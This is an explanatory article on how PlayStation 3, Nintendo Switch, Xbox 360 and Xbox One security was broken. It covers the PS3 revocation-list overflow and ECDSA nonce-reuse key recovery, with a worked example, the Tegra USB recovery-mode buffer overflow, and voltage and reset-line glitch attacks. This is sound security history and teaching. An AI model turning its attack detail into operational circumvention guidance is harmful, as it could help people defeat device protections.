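Sony fixed the USB bug within weeks, so owners looked for a way back to the older firmware. Sony's repair centres could already do this with a USB device that identified itself with a secret key and put the console into a service mode. Because the scheme was symmetric, every console had to contain the same key, and hackers with kernel access found it. They made their own version of the device and combined it with a leaked Sony program that reinstalled firmware without checking whether it was older. Unlike the Xbox 360, the PlayStation 3 did not blow fuses to count its updates, so nothing in the processor prevented the downgrade.

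### The revocation list that overwrote its reader

Fail0verflow used the USB bug to replace Sony's kernel in memory with Linux, which also ran on the slim model. The group could then control the console from a PC and experiment quickly. It found that the isolated core would decrypt almost any Sony program on request and return the result, so the group could read most of Sony's code without any keys, though it still wanted them.

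It got them through lv2ldr, the loader that decrypted the kernel. Before starting the kernel, lv2ldr had to check it against the revocation list, which the main core supplied through the open 8 KB of memory. Lv2ldr copied the list into its closed memory before checking the list's signature, because an attacker on the main core could otherwise have changed the list just after the check.

The loader, lv2ldr, copied the list using the length stated in the list itself, without checking whether that much would fit. The space for the list came just before lv2ldr's own code. When fail0verflow supplied a list with a huge stated length, the copy overwrote that code with the group's instructions. These then ran inside the isolated core, where they could read the loader's decryption keys and pass them out through the open memory. An altered list in flash memory also worked at every start-up, so the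 attack no longer needed a dongle once installed.

Sony could write a corrected lv2ldr, but metldr could not reject the old one. Sony tried to compensate by having the console reread its early programs from flash after starting them, to confirm that they were current. An attacker with suitable hardware could supply the old version for the first read and the current version for the second, and so could keep exploiting a flawed loader on every console already sold.

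### How a repeated nonce reveals the private key

The decryption keys let fail0verflow decrypt Sony's programs and examine their signatures. Sony used ECDSA, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The signer has a private key *d* and picks a nonce *k*, a secret random number that must be new for every signature. The scheme's public values include a large prime *N* and a fixed point *G* on the curve.

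The signer first multiplies *G* by *k*, which gives another point on the curve. The horizontal coordinate of that point, reduced modulo *N*, is called *r*. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from *r* to *k*. If *e* is the hash of the program, the signer then calculates

*s* = (*e* + *d*·*r*) / *k* mod *N*

and publishes *r* and *s* as the signature. The console knows only the public key *Q*, which is *G* multiplied by *d*. It works out the point (*e*/*s*)·*G* + (*r*/*s*)·*Q* and accepts the program if that point's horizontal coordinate matches *r*. The two match for a genuine signature because (*e* + *d*·*r*)/*s* equals *k*, so the console has arrived at the signer's point again without learning *k* or *d*.

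Someone with one signature has one equation for *s* and two unknowns, *d* and *k*. A second signature normally adds another equation but also another unknown nonce, so it does not help. But if the signer uses the same *k* twice, there are two equations and still only two unknowns. The attacker can see that this has happened because *r* is the same in both signatures. Subtracting one equation from the other removes *d* and leaves

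*k* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂) mod *N*

The attacker then puts *k* back into the first equation and gets the private key:

*d* = (*k*·*s*₁ − *e*₁) / *r* mod *N*

For example, let *N* be 101, so every result is the remainder after division by 101. Dividing *x* by *y* then means finding the number that, multiplied by *y*, leaves the same remainder as *x*. The signer has the private key *d* = 37 and signs two programs, with hashes *e*₁ = 50 and *e*₂ = 71, using the same nonce *k* = 20. Let *r* be 15.

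| Step | Calculation | Result modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|
| First signature | *s*₁ = (50 + 37·15)/20 = 605/20 = 100/20 | 5 |
| Second signature | *s*₂ = (71 + 37·15)/20 = 626/20 = 20/20 | 1 |
| Attacker finds the nonce | *k* = (50 − 71)/(5 − 1) = −21/4 = 80/4 | 20 |
| Attacker finds the private key | *d* = (20·5 − 50)/15 = 50/15 | 37 |

The last step works because 37·15 is 555, which leaves a remainder of 50 when divided by 101. The example shows only the arithmetic, since it picks *r* freely instead of calculating it from a curve, and *N* = 101 is small enough for anyone to try all the keys. A real *N* has dozens of digits, which makes guessing impractical, but a computer can still evaluate the two formulas almost instantly. Fail0verflow's slides use different letters, *m* for the nonce and *k* for the private key.

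### A mistake on Sony's side

News reports described Sony's error as the use of one random number for everything. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PlayStation 3 security in response to OtherOS removal*, for example, mentioned "a single random number". The details were slightly different. A participant in *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures*, a newsgroup thread that Grieu (2010) started, quoted a comment on the signatures saying that each key had its own nonce, which followed no pattern but stayed the same in every version of the same loader.

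One participant in the thread suspected that this happened because Sony had written its own version of ECDSA, and another because it had failed to set up its random number generator. The first explanation seems more likely, because a generator that always started in the same state would probably have produced the same nonce for every key. The cryptography blog ImperialViolet (2013) also wrote that Sony had apparently picked a number and put it in the code. Somebody seems to have mistaken the nonce for a fixed part of the key.

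RSA, which Microsoft used for games on the first Xbox, does not have this weakness. ImperialViolet pointed out that, unlike RSA, ECDSA and its older relative DSA give away the private key if the random numbers used in signing are bad. Even a few predictable bits in each nonce are enough if the attacker has many signatures. Grieu noted that RSA can also leak its key, for example when a computer makes an error while using a common method to speed up the calculation. ECDSA, however, requires a fresh secret for every signature. Signing software can avoid the risk of bad random numbers by calculating each nonce from the private key and the message.

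Sony made the mistake on its own computers when it signed the software, so no chip in the console could have prevented it. The consoles correctly accepted valid signatures. Even a chip that rejected a second program with a repeated *r* would not have helped, since an attacker needs only copies of the two files. At most, the hardware could hide the signatures with encryption, which delayed the calculation for lv0 by nearly two years.

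### Which keys hackers obtained

By the time of the talk, fail0verflow could sign kernels, revocation lists and installable packages. One speaker said the group also had the hypervisor's key, but a colleague corrected him. The group lacked the keys for the hypervisor and for games because it had not yet extracted what it needed from their loaders.

Hotz went further up the chain a few days later, when he found his own way to read metldr. He published its key on his website in January 2011, along with a small program to prove that it worked. He, too, relied on the repeated nonce for the private half of the key, and according to The Escapist, he thanked fail0verflow for help with "the asymmetric part". All PlayStation 3 consoles shared these keys, which made the calculation a class break. Engadget's *Hacker GeoHot claims release of PS3 root key* (2011) incorrectly called a console's private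 key "each system's unique code".

Fail0verflow also released tools for signing software. With these tools and Hotz's key, hackers could take apart Sony's firmware, change it and sign it again. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus*, an owner could at one point convert any PlayStation 3 on the market by installing an altered update from a memory stick.

### What Sony could and could not repair

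Sony was partly right when it promised to "fix the issues through network updates". A member of fail0verflow who called himself pytey was also partly right when he told the BBC, as Engadget reported, that only new hardware would fix them.

Sony could not reject the old keys without disabling its existing games, but a console could accept an old signature only on software on a list of genuine programs. Firmware 3.56 ended the reuse of nonces, so hackers could not calculate Sony's new keys in the same way. It also closed the service-mode route to older firmware. In firmware 3.60, Sony moved the loaders previously started by metldr into lv0, which made Hotz's key useless against new versions. Sony also gave newly built consoles a different metldr key and banned hacked consoles from its online network.

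These measures stopped updated consoles from installing unofficial firmware. Consoles running 3.55 or earlier could still install it, but they couldn't play new games without further hacking. In 2011, a dongle called TrueBlue appeared for these older consoles. Its makers had somehow decrypted newer games and signed them again for older firmware, and they sold the dongle that the altered firmware needed to run.

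Sony's new arrangement depended on bootldr, the only program in the early chain whose keys hackers had not yet extracted. Sony had signed lv0 with the same faulty method as everything else, but hackers could not read the signature without bootldr's decryption key. In October 2012 that key appeared on the internet. Hector Martin, the member of fail0verflow known as marcan, confirmed it was genuine by using it to decrypt lv0. He explained the consequences in the comments under Slashdot's *PS3 Encryption Keys Leaked* (2012).

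Martin wrote that bootldr had the same flaw as metldr but was harder to exploit because it ran only at power-on, before an attacker controlled anything else. Fail0verflow had worked out an attack that would restart the console automatically, perhaps for days, and feed it different data each time. The decrypted data would effectively be random instructions, and eventually one would jump to the attacker's code. The group never tried this after Sony's lawsuit. Martin assumed the people behind the leak had used this method or something similar.

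Good Enough Security's *How the PS3 LV0 key was (probably) hacked* (2012) gives almost the same account, but assumes the hackers already had the signing key for lv0. Martin's explanation rules this out, because nobody could calculate the signing key without first decrypting the signature. The blog is right that encryption is a poor substitute for a sound signature. Only encryption protected lv0, and it failed as soon as one key became known.

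The hackers who found the key apparently meant to keep it to themselves, but someone passed their work on, and another group prepared to sell firmware based on it. The first group then published the key, saying that "only the fear of our work being used by others to make money" had made them do so, as Sinclair reported in *PS3 hacked again*.

Martin distinguished between a chain of secrecy and a chain of trust. Sony had permanently lost the secrecy of its software, because a console from 2006 had to be able to decrypt every future update, and hackers now had all the shared keys it would use. Anyone could therefore decrypt and read new firmware on a PC. Sony could add layers of encryption, but the keys to those layers would have to arrive in an update that hackers could also decrypt.

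Sony could still repair the chain of trust by having the later programs check each other with new, properly made signatures. The leak let hackers calculate the private key for lv0, but to use a forged lv0 they had to write it into the console's flash memory, which required special hardware or a console already under the owner's control. Because hackers could sign lv0, *Tech Focus* was not quite correct in stating that they had broken only decryption. It was right about the practical effect, since an owner with current firmware could not use the leak simply by loading a file.

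Sony could not replace bootldr in consoles it had already built, so it could give bootldr a new public key and a new decryption key only in future consoles. This left the PlayStation 3 with a worse permanent flaw than a leaked key alone would have caused.

### Repeated nonces after the PlayStation 3

Other signers have since made similar mistakes. *Not Playing Randomly* (2018) compares Sony's failure with one in Bitcoin, where owners authorise payments with ECDSA signatures that anyone can inspect. In January 2013 Nils Schneider showed how to find repeated nonces in the public record of payments and calculate the affected wallets' private keys, which allow whoever holds them to spend the money.

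*Randomness of random in Cisco ASA* (Benadjila and Ebalard, 2023) reports a much larger case of nonce reuse, found by examining more than 250 million certificates from the internet, the signed files that computers present to identify themselves. About 313,000 of them were ECDSA certificates that Cisco's ASA firewalls had signed for themselves, and around 82,000 of these, or 26%, had duplicate nonces.

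Two signatures made with the same key and nonce reveal the key immediately, as Sony's did. Benadjila and Ebalard could also use nonces shared by different firewalls. Once they had one firewall's private key, they could calculate the nonces in its signatures. If another firewall had used one of those nonces, they could use the formula for *d* to calculate that firewall's private key, which could then expose further nonces. They repeated this in ten steps, breaking more keys.

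Unlike Sony, which had used a fixed number, the firewalls used sound random number generators. But they seeded them with too little randomness, such as a clock reading rounded to a hundredth of a second or a value with only 32 bits. Many machines therefore started in the same state and produced the same numbers. Cisco had announced a fix for weak keys in 2019, but Benadjila and Ebalard found vulnerable versions that the announcement did not cover.

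A firewall of this kind signs its own certificate, so a good source of random numbers in the device could have prevented the failure. Such a source could also protect a chip that uses ECDSA with random nonces for attestation, since the chip must produce a new nonce for each statement it signs. Benadjila and Ebalard recommended that a device without a good source of randomness stop rather than fall back on a bad one.

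## Nintendo Switch: a programming error in code that cannot be changed

Nintendo released the Switch in March 2017 with Nvidia's Tegra X1, a processor already used in tablets and television boxes. Nvidia had also written the processor's boot ROM. Hackers took over this boot ROM by sending a routine request over USB, which caused the ROM to copy far too much data when it responded. They did not have to break a cipher, learn a signing key or open the console.

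### A way in for repairs

In USB recovery mode, the Tegra chip accepts a small program from a connected computer and runs it. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* describes using this mode to install the first software at the factory, when the flash memory is empty, and to repair a device after a failed update, when the damaged software can't start and repair itself. Nvidia put the mode in the boot ROM, where nothing can corrupt it, as yifan.lu's *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* explains.

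The first Xbox also had a factory connection, which Microsoft left unprotected. Nvidia was more careful and made recovery mode on finished products accept only commands with a valid signature from the device's maker. The chip enters this mode if it finds no valid loader in flash, if software requested it before a restart, or if someone holds down certain buttons at power-on. On the Switch, one of these buttons was only an electrical contact, but owners could reach it with a piece of wire.

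The ROM has to handle USB data before it can check a program's signature. Before sending a program, a computer must set up a USB connection by requesting the device's identity and status. These requests follow a public standard and are unsigned, because any computer must be able to send them to any device. The ROM must then receive the whole program before it can check it. For a short time, the chip therefore holds a large amount of unchecked data while responding to requests from the sender, and a signature gives no protection against errors in the code that does this.

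### A two-byte answer

NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018), the US government's record of the flaw, classes it as a buffer overflow, which means that a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, reconstructed the faulty code. When a computer asks a USB device for its status, it also gives the largest number of bytes it will accept. The device should send that many bytes or as many as it has, whichever is fewer. A status answer has two bytes, so the ROM should have copied

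min(stated length, 2)

bytes. If the computer asked about the device as a whole, the ROM did copy two. If it asked about an endpoint, one of the separate channels in a USB connection, the ROM copied the stated length instead. The length is a 16-bit number, so it can be as large as 65,535. Two other standard questions had the same error.

The error was very useful to an attacker because of where the data was in memory. The ROM read the status value from the stack, an area where a program keeps temporary values and return addresses (the locations where it should continue after finishing a routine). The columns below run from lower to higher memory addresses.

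| | USB reply buffer | Stack | Incoming program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | the answer, before the ROM sends it | the status value and return addresses | unchecked data from the computer |
| Copy of 2 bytes | receives the answer | keeps its return addresses | plays no part |
| Copy of 65,535 bytes | overflows | receives new return addresses | supplies most of the bytes |

The attack has four steps:

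1. While its program is still arriving, the computer asks for the status of an endpoint and states a length of up to 65,535 bytes.
2. The ROM starts copying at the status value, runs past the end of the stack and continues into the unchecked program.
3. The copied bytes fill the reply buffer, spill out of it and overwrite the return addresses on the stack.
4. The ROM finishes the routine, reads a return address that the attacker chose and jumps into the attacker's program.

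Nintendo's operating system had defences against this kind of attack, including a randomised memory layout, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict which address to jump to, and a rule that memory cannot be both writable and executable (Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues, 2019, *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security*). The boot ROM had neither. Temkin supposed that Nvidia had left another common defence out of the boot ROM, a marker value that reveals a damaged stack, to save space and keep the code simple.

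The attacker's program ran before the ROM locked anything, so it could read the console's own keys and the ROM, then start any software. The owner had to repeat the attack over USB at each power-on. But the attack changed nothing in the console's storage, so the owner could switch between Linux and Nintendo's system, and fail0verflow considered the attack undetectable by existing software.

The attacker's program ran before the Switch's boot ROM reached the signature check. The maker's signing key stayed secret, and the ROM did not have the cryptographic faults of the first Xbox and the PlayStation 3. The error is closer to the PlayStation 3's USB and revocation-list bugs, in which Sony's code also relied on a length that an attacker supplied. Unlike the Switch's boot ROM, Sony's kernel could be corrected on consoles already sold.

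Giving each Switch its own keys did not help Nintendo either, since the USB attack required no keys and worked on every console. Unique keys do matter in other products. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry on unpatchable roots of trust, gives the example of Siemens's S7-1500 industrial controllers, which all contained the same key material. An attacker could take the security chip from one controller and use it to prepare altered firmware for another.

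### Many discoverers and an early leak

To find the bug, hackers first had to read the boot ROM, which becomes unreadable just before it starts the next program. Several researchers glitched the Tegra X1's supply voltage so that the chip skipped the instruction that blocks access to the ROM, according to Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues did this to a development kit that anyone could buy, assuming it had the same boot ROM as the Switch. They began writing an emulator, a program that imitates the chip, and planned to search for faults by feeding it random input. They found the bug before starting those tests, while working out how recovery mode operated.

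Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a page on a hobbyist wiki, credits fail0verflow with the original discovery of the flaw in January 2018. It also lists Temkin and her group ReSwitched, two individuals, another team and "many others" as having found it independently. Temkin called the attack Fusée Gelée, French for "frozen rocket", and fail0verflow called its version ShofEL2.

Both groups warned the industry before publishing. Fail0verflow told Google, because many Android devices used Tegra chips, and set a 90-day deadline that ended on 25 April 2018. Temkin's agreement with Nvidia set a publication date of 15 June, or earlier if another group published first. She knew this was likely because Team Xecuter had announced a Switch hack that it intended to sell.

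Someone leaked the flaw two days before fail0verflow's deadline. Temkin immediately released her report and a working exploit, and fail0verflow released its own. Temkin told The Register (*I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, 2018) that once an unpatchable exploit was circulating, even underground, the public needed the details to defend itself. That argument is stronger for businesses with Tegra chips in their equipment than for Switch owners, because an attack required physical access to the console and the usual attacker was its owner.

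Nintendo had shipped 14.8 million consoles by then, according to Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018), and all of them had the flaw.

### One supplier, many products

Temkin believed that the flaw affected all Tegra chips before the X2, which Nvidia introduced in 2016. Nvidia's Shield TV and Google's Pixel C tablet both had it. A post on the yifan.lu blog describes using the flaw to repair a Shield TV after installing a wrong file that stopped it from starting. Recovery mode existed for this situation, but without the exploit only Nvidia could have used it, because only Nvidia had the key.

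Cisco (2018) found the chip in four of its Webex products for meeting rooms. Neither Cisco nor Nintendo had written the boot ROM, but someone with access to the USB connection could run unapproved code on Cisco's products too. Cisco released an update that disabled recovery mode, which stayed disabled even if a customer went back to older software. That suggests the update set a fuse, although Cisco did not explain how it worked.

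Temkin had written that no solution existed for devices already sold. She was referring to the fuses that hold corrections to the boot ROM, which are inaccessible after production. The two accounts are compatible if a different fuse controls recovery mode. Even if Nintendo could have made the same change, it would have had less effect on consoles, because Switch owners who wanted to use the flaw could refuse the update, whereas Cisco's customers wanted the protection.

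A researcher later found another flaw in Nvidia's code, this time in the loader that runs after the boot ROM. Rambus' *Selfblow exploits Tegra chipset vulnerability* reported that the flaw affected every Tegra device released up to then except the Switch, for which Nintendo had written its own loader. A customer can replace a supplier's loader but not the boot ROM, because the boot ROM is part of the chip.

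Nvidia's next chip, the Tegra X2, did not have the Fusée Gelée bug, but every Tegra X2 has another unpatchable flaw in its USB recovery mode. Katze presented the flaw in December 2025 in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*. Katze had started with a Magic Leap headset, after the company decided to switch off the servers the headsets needed to activate. The same attack worked on Tesla's Autopilot computers.

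Other suppliers have made similar mistakes. Kozlov and Anufrienko (2026), in *Qualcomm BootROM*, found one in the emergency download mode of seven Qualcomm chips or chip families. The ROM apparently rejected incoming data only if it failed both of two tests, when failing either should have been enough. Kozlov and Anufrienko advised replacing the chip to fix the error.

Google had a better option with the Chromecast, whose Amlogic chip also had a flaw in its USB download mode. Google could restrict access to this mode only because Amlogic had built in an optional password years earlier. According to fredericb.info's *amlogic-usbdl* (2021), Google learned of the flaw in October 2020, set the password on new units in December, and used a software update in February 2021 to add it to units already sold. The bug remained in the ROM, but an attacker now needed the password to reach it.

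Recovery modes are an obvious target, since they load code from outside by design. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues warned that researchers will study any such mode thoroughly, whatever its maker calls it. USB adds to the risk because it is complicated. A maker could omit the mode, but then a failed update might leave customers with devices nobody could repair.

### Corrections for new consoles

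Nvidia could make small corrections to the boot ROM at the factory. Switchbrew's *Fuses* explains that the chip stores these patches in fuses. At start-up, the ROM reads them and sets up a circuit that monitors the processor's requests for code. When the processor requests an instruction at a patched address, the circuit supplies the replacement instead of the original, which remains in the silicon.

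New consoles received one of two fixes at the factory. Switchbrew records that in the first batch of corrected units, a fuse switched recovery mode to a different USB controller mode. This presumably avoided the faulty code. The second batch had a patch for the flaw itself. According to Switchbrew, the patch set the upper eight bits of the stated length to zero, which reduced the maximum from 65,535 bytes to 255. The ROM could still copy more than the correct two bytes, but 255 bytes fitted in the reply buffer and could not reach the return addresses.

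Nintendo could not send these patches to consoles it had already sold, because at the end of production the factory burned a fuse that blocked any further access to the patch fuses. Without that lock, an attacker who gained control of a console once could have installed his own patches in its boot ROM, the root of trust.

The Switch hacker SciresM reported the first corrected consoles in July 2018. They came with system version 4.1.0, which had been out of date since March. From this, Orland (2018), in *Nintendo reportedly rolling out new, more hack-resistant Switch hardware*, inferred that Nintendo had built them before the April leak. If so, the private warnings gave Nintendo time to correct some consoles before most people heard of the flaw. But the old software had a different hole, so SciresM advised people who wanted to hack a new Switch not to update it, according to Engadget's *Nintendo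 reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). Nintendo partly closed that hole in version 6.0.0 and fully in 8.0.0, according to Switchbrew. Orland expected the older consoles to become more attractive to hackers.

Nvidia also revised the chip itself, under the code name Mariko, and Nintendo began selling consoles with it in 2019. The revision removed the USB flaw and several others. One of these, documented by Switchbrew, was that the old ROM used stored memory settings without checking them when the console woke from sleep. Someone who could alter those settings could make the ROM write almost anywhere.

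### Modchips for the corrected models

Owners of corrected consoles could no longer break in with a cable, so hackers returned to soldering in modchips. In 2020 Team Xecuter, whose members US prosecutors later charged, began selling modchips that worked on both the factory-patched consoles and the revised models. These modchips briefly disturb the processor's supply voltage while the boot ROM checks the first program loaded from flash. If this works, the ROM accepts an altered program despite its invalid signature. Otherwise, the modchip restarts the processor and tries again.

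Bittner and colleagues mention that researchers had already skipped signature checks on the original Tegra X1 in this way. When Bittner's team glitched the Tegra X2 and told Nvidia, the company confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable and said that all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. The revised X1 went on sale three years after the X2 appeared, so either Nvidia did not count it as a newer chip or its countermeasures were inadequate.

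Switchbrew lists patches to the revised chip's boot ROM that kept copied data off the stack and lengthened the random delays, which make it harder to disturb the right instruction. The delays did not stop the modchips, probably because a modchip can keep trying until a disturbance coincides with the check.

The corrections still made it considerably harder for owners to bypass the console's security. The USB attack needed a free program, a cable and a piece of wire. To use a modchip, an owner had to buy one, open the console and solder the chip to very small contacts, or pay someone else to install it.

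### What Nintendo's own software could protect

Nintendo took more care over the Switch's software than Microsoft had over the first Xbox's. The system divided its work among many small services and gave each program access only to the services on a signed list. Hackers still found ways around this restriction. For example, a program was supposed to identify itself to the service manager before requesting a service. If it skipped that step, its identification number stayed at zero, and the manager gave unrestricted access to any program with a number below eight.

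Nintendo also did not offer a web browser as a feature, because hackers had used browsers to get into its earlier consoles. But many public Wi-Fi networks require users to log in on a web page, so the console still needed a browser for that. Hackers had the console open their own page as if it were a login page, then used a browser flaw that others had already exploited on iPhones.

Updates could fix software errors like these, which helped protect consoles with a corrected boot ROM. But on the original consoles, the attacker's program ran before any of Nintendo's software, so it could alter the checks as it loaded each part of that software. In April 2018, Engadget pointed out that games had their own encryption and that the exploit might not lead to piracy. By July, Orland was describing pirated software as one of the things the exploit allowed.

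Nintendo's best remaining defence was a small security processor inside the Tegra chip. It held secret keys that the main processors could not read, and it ran privileged programs only if they had a valid signature. At first this gave little protection against the boot ROM attack, because hackers could run Nintendo's signed program on the security processor and read the resulting key.

Starting with system version 6.2.0, in November 2018, the signed program produced a new key and then forced the chip's boot processor to continue with Nintendo's own code. Hackers could not alter the program because they could not sign it, and they could not leave it out because they needed the key to decrypt the new system software. Roussel-Tarbouriech and colleagues called this design "an adept attempt" to secure a console again after a critical flaw in its boot code.

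The attempt failed because the boot processor, which hackers controlled, also controlled the hardware that translated the security processor's memory addresses. The hackers used that hardware to redirect the security processor's reads and writes to memory they had prepared. The signed program then carried out its takeover on a harmless imitation, and the hackers collected the key. In version 7.0.0, Nintendo changed the program to bypass the translation hardware, check for such tricks and produce another new key.

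Hackers next attacked one of the signed programs. The program copied data using a length from an unauthenticated header, so an attacker could overwrite return addresses, as in the boot ROM. Nintendo could write a corrected program, but the security processor could not reject the old one, whose signature remained valid. According to Switchbrew, only new hardware could have changed this.

Part of the problem was a shortage of memory, as on the first Xbox. The security processor had only dozens of kilobytes, which left little room for RSA. Nintendo therefore used symmetric codes to authenticate some programs, and anyone who obtained the key could produce valid codes. In January 2021 hackers published a flaw in the security processor's ROM that let them sign any program they liked. The flaw was Nvidia's, and it too affected all Tegra devices.

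Nintendo kept control of its online service because it ran on Nintendo's servers. The company banned hacked consoles when it detected them, and SciresM warned owners that playing pirated games online could lead to a ban. Owners who stayed offline had little to fear from these bans.

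## Xbox 360 and Xbox One: forcing a chip to skip a check

The modchips for corrected Switches got past a signature check by disturbing the processor's supply voltage. This technique, called fault injection, works even if the program has no bugs. Hackers used a fault attack to take control of the Xbox 360 in 2011. Microsoft designed the Xbox One to resist such attacks, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM with one until 2026.

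### How a disturbance changes a result

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. During each step, electrical signals pass through transistors, and at the end small storage cells called registers record the result. Suppose a step lasts 10 nanoseconds and a comparison normally takes 8. If the supply voltage briefly drops, the transistors switch more slowly and the comparison may take 11. The register then records an old or half-finished value, and the processor continues with it. *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching* (2019) explains voltage glitches as timing errors of this kind.

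An extra clock pulse has a similar effect because it ends a step early. A pulse on the reset line that is too short for a full reset can clear part of the processor and leave the rest running. A small coil above the chip can induce a current in one area, and a laser can release enough charge at a single spot to change one stored bit.

A signature check typically ends like this:

1. Calculate the hash of the loaded program.
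2. Compare it with the expected hash, and store 0 if they match or 1 if they differ.
3. If the stored number is not 0, halt.
4. Start the program.

An attacker who forces the stored number to 0, or makes the processor skip line 3, can start any program, even if the signature scheme is perfect and the signing key remains secret. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) reports that, in simulations, even 20 lines of code often contain about 20 places where a fault would help an attacker. Keysight has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells equipment for this kind of testing, but the figure is plausible because almost every instruction near a check affects the outcome.

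The right moment and strength for the disturbance are hard to find. A disturbance that is too weak does nothing, and one that is too strong crashes the chip. The effect of a given setting is hard to predict, so the attack in the 2019 paper tried all the settings in turn. It succeeded against a consumer device with hardened security, using inexpensive equipment.

### The Xbox 360's reset line

Microsoft released the Xbox 360 in 2005 and corrected the worst faults of the first Xbox. The boot ROM was inside the processor and held 32 KB, 64 times as much as before, which left room for an RSA check of the second loader. A hypervisor checked the signature on every program before letting it run, and the processor encrypted the hypervisor's memory.

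Owners first got into the Xbox 360 through a software error, according to *SoK*, a study of attacks on circuit boards (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024). One version of the hypervisor checked only the lower 32 bits of a number and then used all 64. Microsoft fixed this, and the console's fuses were supposed to stop owners from going back to the faulty version.

Hackers got round the fuses by timing one of the console's checks. To make the console accept the old version, they had to supply a check value that depended on the console's secret key. The console compared their guess with the correct value one byte at a time and stopped at the first wrong byte. A guess with a correct first byte therefore took slightly longer to fail, which let them find the bytes one by one. For a 16-byte value, this takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas guessing all the bytes together could take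 256^16, a 39-digit number. A small circuit attached to the board could find the whole value within a day.

The reset glitch of 2011 worked without the old hypervisor. It was the first fault attack on a console to reach the mass market, sold as modchips. The Xbox 360's second loader calculated a hash of the next program and compared it with the expected value. During this comparison, the modchip pulsed the reset line too briefly to reset the processor. The processor kept running, but the comparison returned zero, meaning "no difference", so the console started an altered program.

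The processor normally ran too fast for a modchip to target the right instruction, so the modchip first slowed it down using a signal that Microsoft had left accessible on the board. It timed the pulse by monitoring a set of pins that indicated the console's progress through the start-up sequence.

The attack often failed, and the console stopped with an error message after five failures in a row. This limit would have made the attack tedious, but a separate small controller enforced it, and Microsoft had encrypted that controller's program without signing it. Hackers changed the program so that the console kept trying.

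Microsoft spent several hardware revisions trying to stop the attack:

| Microsoft's change | Hackers' response |
|---|---|
| Added random delays and repeated checks to the second loader | Put back an older loader that lacked them |
| Removed the wires carrying the progress reports | Reached the pins at the edge of the processor, with a clip-on plastic part |
| Moved the circuit that controlled the processor's speed into another chip | Controlled it there, and gave the modchip a clock of its own |
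| Switched off the progress reports and probably filtered the reset line inside the processor | None known |

The new delays and repeated checks were never fully tested, because hackers could avoid the loader that contained them. They did so partly by altering encrypted data without knowing the key, which was also possible on the first Xbox. The last revision did not rely on the loader. If Microsoft filtered the reset line, as some hackers think, the processor itself would ignore a pulse that was too short.

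Control of the processor also helped people who only wanted to play copied games. Each disc drive shared a secret key with its console, and the main processor could read that key. Hackers who had glitched the processor took the key and installed it in a replacement drive controller that accepted copied discs. An earlier method was to drill into the drive's controller chip to cut a wire, and companies sold kits to help owners drill to the right depth.

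### The Xbox One's security processor

Tony Chen began working on Xbox security in 2011, according to *Tony Chen*, Microsoft's page about his career, and helped design the Xbox One with the chipmaker AMD. The console went on sale in 2013. Its main chip had 28-nanometre features, according to 3mdeb, and altering them would have cost far more than Chen's $600 threshold for a hack. An owner could reach the wires on the board, so Chen's team regarded "every exposed pin" as a point of attack, according to Harrison and colleagues, who quote him.

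Microsoft put a small security processor inside the Xbox One's main chip. It runs the boot ROM, records a hash of each program in the start-up sequence and uses fuses to reject old versions. It also holds the console's secret keys, which no other part of the chip can read. An attacker who took over the Xbox 360's main processor could collect important keys, but on the Xbox One even an attacker who controls the hypervisor can't read them.

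The designers did not trust working memory, so the chip decrypts a game and re-encrypts it with a different key before storing it there. Games, system functions and hardware drivers run in separate virtual machines, which each behave like a separate computer and have their own memory key. If a hacked game writes into the system's memory, the system reads only meaningless data. The system files come as a single read-only package that the console checks as a whole, so switching the console off and on returns it to a state Microsoft approved.

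Keys also change from one version of the software to the next. Breaking one version of the kernel or hypervisor therefore doesn't let an attacker decrypt or run later versions, according to security researcher Markus Gaasedelen's conference talk abstract on Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). The PlayStation 3 lacked this protection, so hackers with the early keys could decrypt every future update.

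This arrangement made most of the software replaceable, but Microsoft could not replace the security processor's boot ROM, which contained only about 19 KB of code. To protect it, Microsoft designed the ROM to require two kinds of signature, pause for random intervals, repeat important checks and produce no debugging output. The hardware also detected errors in the instructions it fetched.

According to 3mdeb, Chen said a research group had already got past some of the console's protections, apparently by buying several consoles, removing the chip's layers one at a time and working out where to drill. Few owners would do that to play copied games. Even so, Chen said nobody had cracked the console for piracy or cheating in almost six years.

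The design had one unavoidable gap, the power supply. Harrison and colleagues point out that cryptography protects a connection only if both ends can do the calculations. A chip can check a signature on a flash chip's contents, but a power supply can't provide one. The chip has to accept whatever voltage arrives at its power pins, which are as exposed as all the others. The Xbox One's designers had made data stolen from the board nearly worthless, but the cheapest attack on their chip was through its power supply.

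### The Bliss attack

Gaasedelen presented his attack, Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in 2026. It used two voltage glitches during a single start-up to take over the security processor's boot ROM. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes both glitches.

The first glitch made the processor skip the loop in which the ROM set up the memory protection unit, a circuit that stops a program from writing to or executing memory it should not use. This left the protection off.

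The second fault occurred while the ROM was copying the next program's header (its opening section) from flash. An attacker can put anything in that header because the ROM has not yet checked its signature. When the copying routine ends, the processor restores saved values, including the address at which to continue. The fault corrupted this step, so the processor took an address from the attacker's data and jumped to code Gaasedelen had placed in the header. Memory protection would normally have prevented the processor from executing that code. The Switch's boot ROM also jumped to an address that an attacker supplied, but the cause there was a programming error that Nvidia could have found by reading the code.

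Gaasedelen's code ran with full privileges on the security processor, before the ROM had prepared any keys or checked any signatures. He could decrypt every stage of the console's software and run unsigned code at any level, including the hypervisor. Microsoft can't repair the fault with an update because the ROM code is in the silicon. The changing keys don't help on these consoles either, because the attacker controls the processor that manages them.

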